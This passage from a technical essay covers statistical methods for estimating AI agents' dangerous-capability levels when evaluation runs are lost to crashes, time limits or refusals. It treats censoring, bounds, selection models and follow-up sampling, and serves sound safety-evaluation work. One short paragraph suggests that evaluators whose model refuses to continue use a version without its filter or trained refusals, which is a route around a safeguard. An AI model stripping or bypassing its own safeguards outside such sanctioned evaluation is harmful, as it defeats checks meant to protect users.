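Both methods succeeded by almost ignoring the incomplete blocks, as score-based weighting did under heavy losses. If a block of 100 loses its five highest values, its highest remaining value is at about the 94th percentile of single values. The chance that a full block's maximum would be that low is 0.94¹⁰⁰, or about 0.2%, so the iterative version treats the block as almost certainly censored. For any plausible parameters, the second term of the likelihood is then close to log 1, or zero, and the block hardly affects the fit.

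The spread of the estimates supports this explanation. When 80 of 100 blocks were incomplete, the iterative estimates had a standard deviation of about 1.3 to 1.35. In samples of only 25 blocks with light random losses, ignoring the losses gave a standard deviation of 1.4. The two should be similar if the fit relied mainly on the 20 complete blocks.

Like weighting, the iterative version therefore fails if the complete blocks are the weak ones, as in the earlier example of an ambitious approach that would score 90 but always crashes. Hard censoring would at least raise the estimate in that example, because the incomplete third of blocks did lose their best run. But the ordinary runs would determine the size of the increase, so by the formula above, the hundred-block estimate would rise only to roughly their thousand-block level, which is at most 70.

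Losing the highest values can also cause an overestimate. With a fifth of the values missing from half the blocks, ignoring the losses gave an average estimate of 23.8, nearly three times the true level. The observed maxima form two clusters, one around 1.6 from the incomplete blocks and one around 5 from the complete ones, and a single GEV curve can cover both only with a very heavy upper tail. A histogram of the maxima would show the two clusters.

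Soft censoring by score failed in a similar way when the same loss affected 80% of blocks. So many high values were missing from F̂ that the best survivor of an incomplete block seemed to be near the 95th percentile. The formula then gave it more than a one-in-three chance of being the true maximum, when the actual chance was zero.

McVittie and Murphy conclude that analysts should choose a method based on what they know about the cause of the losses. The wrong method can put the estimate much too high or too low. When a quarter of the values were missing at random, the iterative version's estimates of the 50-block level averaged 10.1, which is the level for about 240 blocks. When the top 5% were missing from 80% of blocks, soft censoring by score gave 7.36, the level for only 16 blocks. An evaluator cannot tell from the likelihoods which error they are making. McVittie and Murphy's confidence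 intervals do not solve the problem, because how often they contained the true level also depended on the type of loss.

### Why a time limit is informative

A partial score is a bound only on the run that produced it, and using it to estimate capability requires an assumption about what the run would have done next. Standard methods assume non-informative censoring, which here means that runs that timed out would have gone on to score like other runs that reached the same partial score but did not time out. A run that timed out because it stalled might have scored lower than this assumption implies, and one that timed out while attempting something ambitious might have scored higher.

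In an invented example, an agent makes 100 attempts at a ten-step attack. Seventy attempts finish. Ten of these reach step six, and two of those ten complete at least nine steps. The other 30 hit the time limit just after step six. The table shows how the estimated capability depends on what those 30 would have done.

| Timed-out runs | How many would complete nine steps | Share of all runs | Chance that the best of ten runs does |
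|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled in a loop | 0 of 30 | 2% | 18% |
| Like finished runs that reached step six | 6 of 30 | 8% | 57% |
| Following a slow but better plan | 18 of 30 | 20% | 89% |

A log of final and partial scores would look the same in all three cases. Standard methods always give the estimate in the middle row, which overstates capability if the runs had stalled and understates it if they were attempting something ambitious. Both kinds of run occur in practice, as Golev's idle agents and GPT 5.4's slow but productive attempts showed.

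A time limit stops each run at whatever score it has reached. Even when the limit is the same for every run, that score depends on the run's pace, which may be related to how well the run would eventually have done. A medical study of survival time that ends on a fixed date avoids this problem because its outcome is itself a length of time, and the end date is unrelated to how much longer a patient would have lived.

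An evaluator can avoid this problem by estimating how long the agent takes to complete nine steps. A run that hasn't completed them after eight hours needs more than eight hours, if it would ever succeed. Since every run also has the same time limit, survival methods can validly estimate the share of runs that succeed within any time up to eight hours. They provide no direct evidence about later times, so the evaluator still has to make an assumption about runs with a longer limit.

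More detailed logs can make the assumption about partial scores more plausible, because they show differences between runs with the same score. For example, they can show whether an agent completed step six five minutes before the limit, or completed it five hours earlier and then repeated the same command until time ran out.

### Estimating the tail without its largest values

Some methods need no record of which blocks lost runs. Zou, Davis and Samorodnitsky (2017), in *Extreme Value Analysis Without the Largest Values*, consider a sample that is missing an unknown number of its highest values. They estimate both that number and the shape of the tail from the remaining values.

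Their starting point is the Hill estimator, a standard way to measure heavy tails. It takes the k highest values and averages their logarithms, then subtracts the logarithm of the next value down:

H(k) = (1/k) Σ log X₍ᵢ₎ − log X₍ₖ₊₁₎,

where X₍₁₎ is the highest value, X₍₂₎ the second highest, and so on. If the chance of exceeding x falls as a power of x, H(k) is an estimate of the shape parameter ξ. A plot of H(k) against k is then roughly flat over a range of k.

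If the d highest values are missing, the plot instead rises smoothly from near zero. The highest remaining values lie close together because the far tail is gone. Zou and colleagues show that H(k) is then approximately

ξ[1 − (d/k) log(1 + k/d)].

With 50 values missing, the average is 31% of ξ when k = 50, 45% when k = 100 and 76% when k = 500. The plot's curvature therefore indicates d, and its height indicates ξ. Zou and colleagues also derive how far the plot should deviate from this curve by chance. They choose the d and ξ that make the observed plot most likely, with a correction for tails that only approximately follow a power law.

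Simulations that removed the top 50 to 200 values from sets of 500 to 10,000 estimated the number missing fairly accurately. For exact power laws, the fitted tail was somewhat too light, especially when the fit used few of the remaining values.

To test the method on real data, they estimated how many values were missing, deleted some more, and checked whether the estimate rose by the number deleted. For the 5,000 highest follower counts on the social network Google+, the estimate was about 150 missing values, and it rose to about 550 after they deleted another 400.

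Zou and colleagues also ran this check on 125 earthquakes between 1900 and 2014 that each killed at least 1,000 people. The method estimated that 15 to 20 of the highest death tolls were missing from the full list. With the top ten deleted, it estimated that 25 to 30 were missing. The estimate rose by the right amount, but it is hard to believe that the list had left out 15 earthquakes deadlier than any on it. More probably, death tolls stop following a power law at the top. Zou and colleagues mention possible reasons, such as physical limits on earthquake size and improvements in rescue. The method can therefore pass this check even when the "missing" values never existed.

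### Why bounded scores fit these methods badly

A maximum possible score can produce the same pattern as missing runs. Suppose 500 complete runs have scores spread evenly between 0 and 100. The Hill estimate is about 0.05 from the top 50 runs and 0.39 from the top 250. It rises as more runs are included, as it would if the highest scores were missing. The true shape parameter is −1, but the Hill estimator cannot return a negative value, because the average logarithm of the k highest scores is never below the logarithm of the next-highest score.

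The method can also misjudge the tail when scores have no maximum, if that tail is light. Zou and colleagues tested it on 500 exponential values with none missing, and it estimated a shape of about 0.3 when the true value is 0. They regard the test as a success because the method estimated that only 0 to 3.6 values were missing. On the invented task with location 60 and scale 8, the same error in shape would raise the hundred-block return level from 97 to 139, although the maximum score is 100.

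One possible remedy is to convert each score s, expressed as a fraction of the maximum, to the odds s/(1 − s), a variant of Zhou's logit transformation. If the logits have an exponential tail, the odds have a power-law tail, as the Hill estimator requires. The logits of Zhou's toxicity scores had a tail close to exponential above the 99th percentile, but agent scores may behave differently.

The method also assumes that every missing score is higher than every remaining one. This might hold if a safety filter stops every run at a certain stage of an attack, but it fails if crashes remove only half of the strongest runs, because the other half still appear in the log. Unlike seismologists, evaluators often know how many runs they lost. If the method estimates 15 missing scores when only six runs failed, the scale or the shape of the tail must explain at least part of the pattern.

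*Layered Hill Estimator for Extreme Data in Clusters* (Kang and Owada, 2024) offers a way to estimate the tail without estimating the number of missing values. Its data are points in space, such as positions on a plane, and the tail describes how quickly the points thin out away from the centre. The second-layer estimator uses only pairs of points within a fixed distance of each other. Points far from the centre are so sparse that two rarely lie close together, so these pairs lie closer in, and losing the outermost points hardly affects the estimate.

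In simulations with 10,000 points and a true tail exponent of 2.5, Kang and Owada removed the 15 outermost points. The ordinary Hill estimate rose from 2.53 to 3.67, which made the tail look much too light, while the second-layer estimate stayed at 2.48. The second-layer estimator was less reliable when the data only approximately followed a power law. For one such distribution with a true exponent of 0.5, its estimate ranged from 0.51 to 0.17 depending on how many pairs it used, even with no points missing.

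Kang and Owada assume a power-law tail and, for simplicity, points spread equally in all directions. A run's score is a single number, and the evaluator would have to decide how close two scores must be to count as a pair. On a scale with a maximum, strong runs often cluster near the top instead of thinning out. Close pairs then occur among the highest scores too, so losing the best runs would remove the pairs the estimate depends on.

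## What can be concluded when loss depends on the unseen score?

The theorem of Molenberghs and colleagues implies that if strong runs are more likely to crash than weak ones, every correction needs an assumption that cannot be confirmed from the log. The theorem does not establish how much return levels can differ between two models that fit equally well. An invented example with exact figures shows that the difference can be large for a maximum.

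### Two worlds with the same log

Suppose scores have no upper limit and follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that a run scores above y with probability e^(−y). Each block holds 25 runs. A run that would score y finishes with probability e^(−y/4), so runs that would score near zero almost always finish, while a run that would score 8 finishes only 14% of the time. This could happen if each point took about 250 calls to the model and each call had a 0.1% chance of ending the run. The log records which runs crashed but not how far they had got.

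The share of runs that survive is

∫ e^(−y) · e^(−y/4) dy = ∫ e^(−1.25y) dy = 1/1.25 = 0.8,

so crashes remove 20% of runs. Dividing by this share gives the density of the surviving scores:

e^(−1.25y)/0.8 = 1.25e^(−1.25y).

This is an exponential distribution with rate 1.25 and mean 0.8.

Now imagine a second world, where the model is weaker. Before any crashes, its scores follow an exponential distribution with rate 1.25, and crashes remove 20% of runs at random. The survivors' scores again have density 1.25e^(−1.25y). In both worlds each run has the same 20% chance of crashing, independently of the others, so the numbers of survivors, their scores and the block maxima all have the same distributions. We therefore couldn't tell which world we were in, however many runs we added. The economist Charles Manski calls this a problem of identification, which persists however large the sample,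 as distinct from statistical imprecision, which shrinks as data accumulate. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) uses missing outcomes as a leading example, because a larger sample also brings more missing values.

The 100-block return level x satisfies F(x)²⁵ = 0.99. A single run must therefore exceed it with probability 1 − 0.99^(1/25) = 0.000402, or about once in 2,500 runs. In the first world,

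e^(−x) = 0.000402, so x = 7.82.

In the second,

e^(−1.25x) = 0.000402, so x = 7.82/1.25 = 6.26.

The adjustment for the number of surviving runs estimates how high the best of 25 runs would score if all of them scored like survivors. With enough data, it gives about 6.26 in both worlds as the score that the block maximum exceeds once in 100 blocks. This is correct in the second world, but in the first world the block maximum exceeds 6.26 once in 21 blocks.

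In both worlds, the chance that a run survives and scores above x is 0.8e^(−1.25x). This equals 0.000402 at x = 6.08, so an evaluator who ignored the losses would estimate 6.08 in either world. In the first world, the adjustment closes only about a tenth of the gap between 6.08 and the true value of 7.82. Diagnostic plots would not reveal the problem, because the observed maxima fit a GEV distribution with shape zero equally well in both worlds.

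### Bounds without assumptions

One response is to assume nothing about the lost runs. For any threshold t, some share of all the runs started both survived and scored above t. If every lost run would have scored t or less, this share is the true chance of exceeding t. If every lost run would have scored above t, the true chance is this share plus the share lost. So

P(R = 1, Y > t) ≤ P(Y > t) ≤ P(R = 1, Y > t) + P(R = 0).

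Manski introduced this kind of bound in 1989 and recommends starting with it. He considers the assumption that data are missing at random rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment, and argues that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible.

For an average, the bounds can be useful. If crashes remove 20% of runs and the survivors average 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, the true mean lies between 40 and 60. For the best of 25 runs, the upper bound on the chance of exceeding t is

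1 − [1 − P(R = 1, Y > t) − 0.2]²⁵,

which is at least 1 − 0.8²⁵ = 0.996, even if no surviving run ever scores above t. The reason is simple: 99.6% of blocks have lost at least one run, and that run could have scored anything. The table shows how the bounds depend on the loss rate, ignoring sampling error.

| Runs lost | Width of the bounds on a mean (0–100 scale) | Upper bound on the chance that the best of 25 exceeds a threshold no survivor exceeds |
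|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 points | 99.6% |
| 5% | 5 points | 72% |
| 1% | 1 point | 22% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 points | 2.5% |

Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, gives the corresponding bounds for quantiles. The upper bound on a quantile is informative only if the share of observed values is at least the quantile's level. The 100-block return level for blocks of 25 is the 99.96th percentile of single runs, so its upper bound is informative only if the evaluator loses at most one run in about 2,500. If more runs are lost, the only upper bound is the highest score on the scale.

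The lower bound is still informative. In the two-worlds example it is 6.08, the same as the estimate that ignores the lost runs. The adjusted figure of 6.26 is not a lower bound, because the lost runs could have been weaker than the survivors.

Losses loosen the bounds less when they cluster in a few blocks. If an outage destroys a fifth of the blocks and leaves the others complete, the upper bound in the first row of the table falls from 99.6% to 20%. But the 100-block return level still has no upper bound below the top of the scale, because such a bound would require more than 99% of blocks to be complete.

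According to Manski, the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a similar worst-case analysis for survey non-response in 1954, but Cochran later judged the resulting errors too large to be useful. Manski replies that when the bounds are wide, researchers should accept that they cannot draw the conclusions they want. Both views have some merit for a maximum score. The upper bound gives an evaluator almost no help in ranking models or choosing precautions, but it does show that any reassuring figure depends on an assumption about the lost runs.

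*AGIBenchmark* gets bounds of this kind by counting unscorable attempts first as failures and then as successes. The benchmark, from November 2026, tests 15 open-weight models on 24 everyday, business and technical tasks. When two conditions are compared, the lower bound counts unscorable attempts as failures in the changed condition and as successes in the baseline, and the upper bound does the opposite. All 1,080 attempts were scorable, so the bounds equaled the estimates.

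Those bounds apply only to capability within the benchmark's limits. Another 23 attempts ended when they reached the limit of 98,304 output tokens, and the benchmark graded them on the state they left behind. Such limits can affect results. Before the main test, the team raised its output limits because the earlier ones had cut off successful work by models that reason at length. One model with eight billion parameters hit the token limit in 10 of 72 attempts, so the bounds on its success rate could be up to 14 percentage points apart if the goal were to estimate capability with a higher limit.

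### How strongly must loss depend on score to change the conclusion?

An evaluator can try a range of assumptions between assuming nothing and assuming random loss. Molinari describes sensitivity analysis as starting from a model that gives a single answer, relaxing its more suspect assumptions and reporting the resulting set of answers. Here the suspect assumption is that a run's chance of surviving does not depend on its score.

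In the two-worlds example, let the chance of survival be a·e^(−ky), where a is at most 1 and k is at least 0. If k is zero, losses are random. The larger k is, the more the crashes favour strong runs. The log shows the density of scores among survivors and the share that survive, and their product is

0.8 × 1.25e^(−1.25y) = e^(−1.25y).

This must equal the true density f(y) times the chance of survival, so

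f(y) = (1/a)e^(−(1.25 − k)y).

A density must integrate to 1, so a = 1/(1.25 − k). The true scores are therefore exponential with rate 1.25 − k, and the 100-block return level is 7.82/(1.25 − k). Because a cannot exceed 1, k cannot exceed 0.25.

| k | Survival at a score of 0 | Survival at a score of 7 | 100-block return level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 6.26 |
| 0.05 | 83% | 59% | 6.52 |
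| 0.10 | 87% | 43% | 6.80 |
| 0.15 | 91% | 32% | 7.11 |
| 0.20 | 95% | 23% | 7.45 |
| 0.25 | 100% | 17% | 7.82 |

Suppose a model needs stronger precautions if its 100-block return level reaches 7. The estimate is below 7 if runs are lost at random, but it reaches 7 at k = 0.133, where the chance of survival falls from 90% for a run that scores 0 to 35% for one that scores 7. Analysts call this value of k the tipping point. The evaluator can then ask whether crashes could plausibly be that selective, given what is known about their causes. They probably could not be if most came from a provider outage, but they easily could be if most came from memory exhaustion during ambitious plans.

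The tipping point for a single threshold can also be stated without a formula for survival. About one in 6,300 surviving runs scores above 7. For the return level to reach 7, about one in 730 lost runs would have to score above 7, which is 8.7 times the rate among survivors. This version is easier to check against transcripts, but with a few hundred runs, the one-in-6,300 figure is itself an extrapolation.

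#### Why the range is narrower than it should be

The upper end of the range from 6.26 to 7.82 depends on the assumed exponential form, so the range is a bound only under that assumption. A value of k above 0.25 would give runs with scores near zero a survival probability above 1. The limit on how selectively crashes can remove the best runs therefore comes from the survival of the worst runs, which is hardly relevant to how often the best ones crash.

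Another common form sets the odds of loss at score y, meaning the chance of loss divided by the chance of survival, to c·e^(by). *Non-standard conditionally specified models for non-ignorable missing data* (Franks, Airoldi and Rubin, 2016) shows that, for a broad class of distributions, lost scores then belong to the same family as surviving ones, with a shifted parameter. In the example, lost scores are exponential with rate 1.25 − b.

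With b = 0.5, the chance of survival is 87% at a score of 0 and 17% at a score of 7. The 17% is almost the same as in the last row of the table, but the return level is 8.36 instead of 7.82. With b = 0.75, survival at a score of 7 falls to 5% and the return level is 12.4. As b approaches 1.25, the return level grows without limit. All these versions imply the same 20% loss rate and the same distribution of surviving scores.

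An evaluator should therefore try more than one form for the survival curve and allow for weak runs crashing more often. If k were negative, the return level would be below 6.26.

#### The same calculation for a fitted GEV distribution

The method carries over to a GEV fit. Take the invented task with location 60, scale 8 and shape 0, and suppose that these values come from a fit that adjusts for random loss. Let 80% of all runs survive, and let the chance of survival above 60 be 0.8e^(−k(y − 60)). Dividing the survivors' density by this chance, as before, gives an r-block return level of

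60 + {−log[−log(1 − 1/r)] − log(1 − 8k)} / (1/8 − k).

If runs are lost at random, the estimated ten-block level is 78.0. If the chance of finishing halves with every 40 points above 60, the estimate is 82.3, and if it halves with every 20 points, the estimate is 88.5. The estimate reaches the danger threshold of 85 when the chance halves about every 27 points, so that 42% of runs heading for a score of 85 finish. Selection that strong is easy to imagine, so an estimate of 78 would be weak evidence that the ten-block level is below 85.

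### Selection models

Sensitivity analysis gives a range, but an evaluator may want a single figure. In *Accounting for missing data when modelling block maxima*, Simpson and Northrop acknowledge that their adjustment does not cover cases such as when fast water damages a river gauge. They suggest modelling the loss process explicitly, perhaps with recorded variables that help explain it.

A selection model does this by combining a distribution for all the scores with a formula for the chance that a run with a given score survives. The best-known version comes from the economist James Heckman (1979), and economists often use it for wages, which they observe only for people who have jobs. In the terms of an evaluation, it has two equations:

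- The score is Y = βx + U, where x is recorded information such as the type of plan.
- The run survives if γz + V is above zero, where z is recorded information that affects survival.

U and V stand for everything the log does not record. The model assumes that they are jointly normal, with correlation ρ. If strong runs crash more often than x and z can explain, ρ is negative. The average score of surviving runs is then

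βx + ρσ·φ(γz)/Φ(γz),

where σ is the standard deviation of U, and φ and Φ are the standard normal density and distribution function. The analyst estimates γ from which runs survived, calculates the ratio φ/Φ for each run, and then estimates β and ρσ from the surviving scores.

#### What identifies a selection model

The most credible way to estimate ρ is to use an exclusion restriction, which requires a variable in z that changes a run's chance of survival but has no effect on its score. Memory size probably fails this requirement, because Anthropic's experiment suggests that extra memory also lets agents solve new tasks. The number of times the harness retries a failed call may be a better choice, because it affects whether a run survives an outage and should hardly affect what the agent does.

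An exclusion restriction by itself only narrows the bounds. In Manski's example, the survival rates for three doctors' patients have bounds of 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1. If the true rate is the same for all three groups, it must lie between 0.5 and 0.6. Likewise, if a harness loses 20% of runs with few retries and 2% with many, and the retry setting does not affect scores, the bounds for runs with many retries also apply to runs with few. If no surviving run exceeds a given threshold, the upper bound on the chance that the best of 25 runs exceeds it then falls from 99.6% to 40%.

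To get a single answer, *Distribution Regression with Sample Selection* (2018) adds the condition that the dependence between outcome and selection is the same at every value of the excluded variable. Retries could easily violate this condition. Most losses might come from random outages when there are few retries, but after many retries the remaining losses might come mainly from ambitious runs that exhaust their memory, which would make the link between score and loss stronger.

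*Quantile Selection in the Gender Pay Gap* (2025) takes the opposite approach and uses variables that help explain the outcome but are not directly related to selection. For example, an evaluator might vary how many hints the agent gets, if hints raise scores and affect crashes only through the scores. That condition would fail if hints also shortened runs, leaving less time for a crash.

A third possibility is to use a group of runs that almost never crash. *Locally robust semiparametric estimation of sample selection models without exclusion restrictions* (2024) describes this strategy, known as identification at infinity, which works because the selection problem disappears where survival is nearly certain. It helps an evaluator only if those runs are otherwise like the rest. For example, short runs on easy tasks may all survive, but an evaluator can learn little from them about long runs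 on hard tasks.

#### When the assumed formula supplies the answer

Without any of these, the answer depends on the assumed formulas. The two-worlds example shows how this can mislead. Suppose an evaluator in the first world correctly assumes that scores are exponential but uses the odds formula, c·e^(by), for the losses. Under these assumptions, the surviving scores can be exactly exponential only if b is zero. The evaluator would therefore conclude that losses are random and report a return level of 6.26, with a confidence interval that narrows around this wrong value as data accumulate. If the evaluator had instead assumed that survival is exactly e^(−ky), with the constant a fixed at 1, they would have estimated k = 0.25 from the same log and reported the correct return level of 7.82.

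Similarly, Zou and colleagues can estimate how many of the largest values are missing only because they assume a power-law tail.

Franks and colleagues favour a version attributed to the statistician John Tukey, which avoids assuming a distribution for the complete scores. It multiplies the density of the surviving scores, which the analyst can estimate and check, by the odds of loss:

density of lost scores ∝ density of surviving scores × P(loss | y)/P(survival | y).

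The odds of loss are then the only part that cannot be checked against the data, though engineers may know something about them. The product has a finite total only if the odds do not rise too fast, which is why b had to stay below 1.25. The method also fails if no runs above a certain score survive, just as weighting fails if no runs of some kind survive.

### Pattern-mixture models

A pattern-mixture model describes the lost runs directly, without saying how the chance of loss depends on the score. The chance that a run exceeds x is a weighted average of the chances for surviving and lost runs. In the two-worlds example it is

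P(Y > x) = 0.8e^(−1.25x) + 0.2·P(Y > x | lost).

The log provides the first term and the 0.2, and the analyst has to supply the rest. Franks and colleagues note that analysts commonly shift or stretch the distribution of observed values. The table compares four choices, all of which fit the log perfectly.

| How lost runs would have scored | Their average score | Average of all runs | 100-block return level |
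|---|---|---|---|
| Like surviving runs | 0.8 | 0.80 | 6.26 |
| One point higher than surviving runs | 1.8 | 1.00 | 6.58 |
| Twice as high as surviving runs | 1.6 | 0.96 | 9.95 |
| As in the first world | 1.8 | 1.00 | 7.82 |

These models are easier to discuss with people who know the evaluation, because an engineer may have no opinion about the parameter k but a fairly good idea of whether crashed runs were doing better than the others. But even a correct answer to that question does not determine the return level. The second and fourth rows have the same average for lost runs, yet their return levels are more than a point apart. The third row has a lower average than either and a much higher return level, because stretching a distribution moves its highest values the most.

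### Why the assumption matters most in the tail

Economists usually apply selection models to averages or to quantiles in the body of a distribution, where many observed values limit the error from a wrong formula. Among the highest scores, there are too few observed values to do this. In the two worlds, the average scores are 1 and 0.8, a difference of 25%, but the chance of exceeding a score x differs by a factor of e^(x/4). That factor is 1.3 at a score of 1, 2.1 at a score of 3 and 7.1 at a score of 7.82.

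The surviving runs also provide little evidence at high scores, where the assumption about survival matters most. In an evaluation with 500 runs, about 400 would survive, and the best of them would score about 5.3 on average. The model's survival rates at scores of 7 or 8 are therefore extrapolated from lower scores. The evaluator also extrapolates the distribution of surviving scores, and dividing it by the extrapolated survival rates compounds the errors. If the true chance of survival at high scores is half of what the model assumes, strong runs are twice as common as estimated.

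A rare strategy among the lost runs can also determine the result. If only one lost run in 400 would have scored above 20, the 100-block return level is at least 20. A pattern-mixture model that shifts or stretches the survivors' scores excludes this possibility by assumption.

### Deciding with a range of answers

An evaluator with a range from 6.26 to 7.82 and a danger threshold of 7 must still make a recommendation. Manski argues that a decision-maker need not choose among models that fit equally well. He favours minimax regret, which measures how far each option falls short of the best option in each possible state of the world, then selects the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

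Suppose unnecessary precautions carry a loss of 1 and failing to protect against a dangerous model carries a loss of 20. The worst shortfall is then 1 if the evaluator recommends precautions, which occurs when the return level is really below 7, and 20 if the evaluator does not. Under the rule, the evaluator should therefore recommend precautions, without having to assign probabilities to the two worlds.

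The rule's recommendation depends on how selective the evaluator thinks the crashes could be. With assumption-free bounds and a 20% loss rate, the return level could always be above the threshold, so these costs would lead to precautions for every model, however low its surviving scores. If the evaluator considers only random loss possible, the same costs would lead to no precautions in this example. That dependence is a good reason to publish the tipping point along with the recommendation.

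## How can evaluators reduce the dependence on assumptions?

Evaluators can run the agent again, give it more time or memory, or resume a run from where it stopped. Resuming a lost run shows what it would have scored. Evaluators more often replace lost runs with new ones, which usually does not provide that information.

### Why replacement runs leave the bias in place

*Async-RBench* repeats runs lost to infrastructure faults under the same settings until every slot has exactly one valid score, and never picks the best of several valid attempts. *AGIBenchmark* allows one rerun and keeps both records. *Accelerate Bench* specifies each replacement run in advance, uses its result whatever it is, and also releases the failed runs.

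These rules stop evaluators from choosing the results they prefer, but they do not recover the scores of strong runs that crash. Let f(y) be the density of single scores and π(y) the chance that a run heading for score y survives. If the evaluator repeats a run until one attempt survives, the final score has density

f(y)π(y) / ∫ f(u)π(u) du,

which is the density of surviving scores, however many attempts it takes. In the two-worlds example, replacement would fill every block of 25 and give a 100-block return level of 6.26 in both worlds, although the true level is 7.82 in one of them. It does the same job as adjusting for the number of surviving runs, but uses extra compute.

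Suppose an evaluator starts 200 runs and 40 crash. Of the 160 that finish, 8 score above a dangerous threshold, a rate of 5%. Replacing the 40 missing scores takes about 50 new runs, because a fifth of those also crash. About two of the 40 new scores will exceed the threshold, so the rate is still 5%. The results now contain 200 valid scores, and a reader who sees only those scores cannot tell that any run failed.

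Replacing a failed run works well when the fault has nothing to do with the run. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) at first counted 30 episodes that ended in connection errors as failures. It then adopted the rule that infrastructure faults are "rerun, never counted", which is a clear improvement for network outages.

A rerun can sometimes reproduce the lost run itself. *AGIBenchmark* repeats runs with the same random seed, on models its operators host themselves. Eleven of its runs accidentally ran twice. The three pairs that ran on the same rented machine instance matched token for token, while the eight pairs that ran under different graphics driver versions all diverged. Three pairs are little evidence, but they suggest that an evaluator who controls the hardware may be able to replay a run that an outside fault interrupted and continue it past that point. A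 run that exhausted its memory would crash again unless the replay had more.

### Continuing a random sample of the lost runs

Evaluators usually have to continue a lost run from a saved state, so they need to keep a copy of the agent's message history and working environment from shortly before the failure. If the run was lost because it hit a limit, the continuation needs a larger limit. When *Accelerate Bench* continued interrupted runs, the original run and its continuation together took a median of 2.9 hours.

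Continuing every lost run may be too expensive, but continuing a random sample of them is enough for an unbiased estimate. Hansen and Hurwitz proposed this approach for surveys in *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (1946, reprinted in part in 2004). In their design, called double sampling, researchers mail everyone a cheap questionnaire, then send interviewers to a random sample of the people who did not reply. *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) describes a recent use in the Canadian Social Survey, which limited its follow-up calls to a random subsample.

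The estimated rate is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂,

where w₁ and w₂ are the shares of runs that finished and were lost, p₁ is the rate among finished runs, and p₂ is the rate among continued runs. Suppose the evaluator continues 10 of the 40 lost runs, chosen at random, and 4 exceed the threshold. Then

p = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.12.

The estimated rate rises from 5% to 12%, and the chance that the best run in a block of ten exceeds the threshold rises from 40% to 72%.

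*Double sampling for informatively missing data* (Levis, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022) proves that following up a sample of the lost cases can recover the full distribution of outcomes, even when the original outcomes are missing not at random (MNAR). This requires that, among lost cases with the same record, successful follow-up does not depend on the unseen outcome, and that every kind of lost case has some chance of follow-up. Both conditions hold by design if the evaluator chooses lost runs at random for follow-up and all of the chosen runs finish.

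The method recovers the whole distribution, so it also works for graded scores. *Causal Quantile Treatment Effects with missing data by double-sampling* (2023) applies it to quantiles. In the example, the evaluator gives each continued run a weight of four and can then estimate the distribution of the block maximum as with inverse probability weights.

Evaluators may be tempted to continue the runs that are easiest to restart. *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs* (Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel, 2018) describes the same habit among survey staff, who may pursue "quick wins" from people similar to those who have already replied. That raises the response rate but leaves much of the bias.

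Continuing an interrupted run does not correct the other effects of tight limits. They can lead an agent to choose a less ambitious plan, and Anthropic's resource experiment suggests they can also worsen performance in runs that finish.

### How much a small follow-up can establish

With 4 successes in 10 continued runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate among lost runs is 12% to 74%. If the other figures are exact, the overall success rate is then between 6% and 19%, and the chance that at least one of ten runs succeeds is between 49% and 87%. Even 49% is above the 40% the evaluator would have reported without a follow-up.

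A follow-up that finds no strong runs is less conclusive. If none of the ten had exceeded the threshold, the estimated overall rate would be 4%, but up to 26% of lost runs could still be strong, which would make the overall rate 9%. If all 40 lost runs were continued and none exceeded it, the upper figure for the overall rate would be about 5%. Continuing ten runs can therefore reveal a large bias but cannot rule out a moderate one. It could also easily miss a rare strategy. If one of the 40 lost runs would have set a new record, a sample of ten would have a 25% chance of including it.

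Thompson and colleagues warn that the added sampling error can completely offset the reduction in bias. In the example, the follow-up raises the standard error from 1.7 to 3.5 percentage points, but without it the estimate is seven points too low if the true rate is 12%. If lost runs were no stronger than the others, the follow-up would raise the standard error only to about 1.9 points.

### When continued runs fail again

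Suppose that three of the ten continued runs crash again and the other seven finish, including the four strong ones. The survey methods that Thompson and colleagues describe assume that repeat failures are missing at random. Under that assumption, the success rate among lost runs would be 4 out of 7, and the best of ten runs would have an 81% chance of succeeding. The assumption is no safer than it was for the original losses, because the most demanding runs may be the ones that fail twice.

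*Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (Coppock, Gerber and colleagues, 2017) instead applies worst-case bounds to the outcomes still missing after a follow-up. If all three runs still missing an outcome would have failed, the best of ten has a 72% chance of success. If all three would have succeeded, the chance is 86%. Before the follow-up, the bounds were 34% and 94%. In a survey experiment from the paper, 536 of 1,980 people had not reported an outcome, which was measured from 0 to 6. A follow-up on 100 of them reduced the width of the bounds on the treatment effect from 3.25 points to 0.91.

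Some runs may fail however often the evaluator continues them. Survey statisticians use the term "hard core" for people who don't respond however often they are contacted, and *Ratio estimation with subsampling the nonrespondents* (Rao, 1986) proposes estimators for surveys that include such people. In AI evaluations, refusals are a likely hard core. *AOS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that manage changing workloads, reports two reruns of Claude Opus 5 that ended because the model refused to continue. Raising the time or memory limit does not help with refusals, so the evaluator has to either get access to a version of the model without the filter or the trained refusals, or report bounds.

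### How many runs to continue

If each original run takes one unit of compute and each continuation takes two, continuing ten runs adds 20 units to the original 200. Using those 20 units for ordinary runs instead would reduce the standard error of the uncorrected rate from 1.7 to 1.6 points but would not reduce the bias. The 50 replacement runs in the earlier example use as much compute as 25 continuations.

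The best number to continue depends on how variable the lost runs are. Let n be the number of runs started, S² the variance of the outcome across all runs, S₂² its variance among lost runs, and k the number of lost runs for each one continued. The variance of the estimated rate is approximately

[S² + w₂(k − 1)S₂²] / n.

If a continuation costs c times as much as an original run, the most precise estimate for a given total budget comes from

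k = √[c(S² − w₂S₂²)/S₂²],

or from k = 1 if the formula gives less than 1. In the example, S² is 0.106 and S₂² is 0.24, so k is about √(0.24c). The evaluator should therefore continue every lost run unless a continuation costs more than about four times as much as an ordinary run. Lost runs deserve this much of the budget because their results are so uncertain.

Because the evaluator does not know S₂² in advance, they can start with a small random sample. *Stop or Continue Data Collection* (2015) describes how a survey agency could then decide whether to collect more data. The agency simulates plausible answers for the people who did not reply, draws hypothetical follow-up samples of different sizes from those answers, and compares the gain in accuracy with the cost.

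### Setting limits that few runs reach

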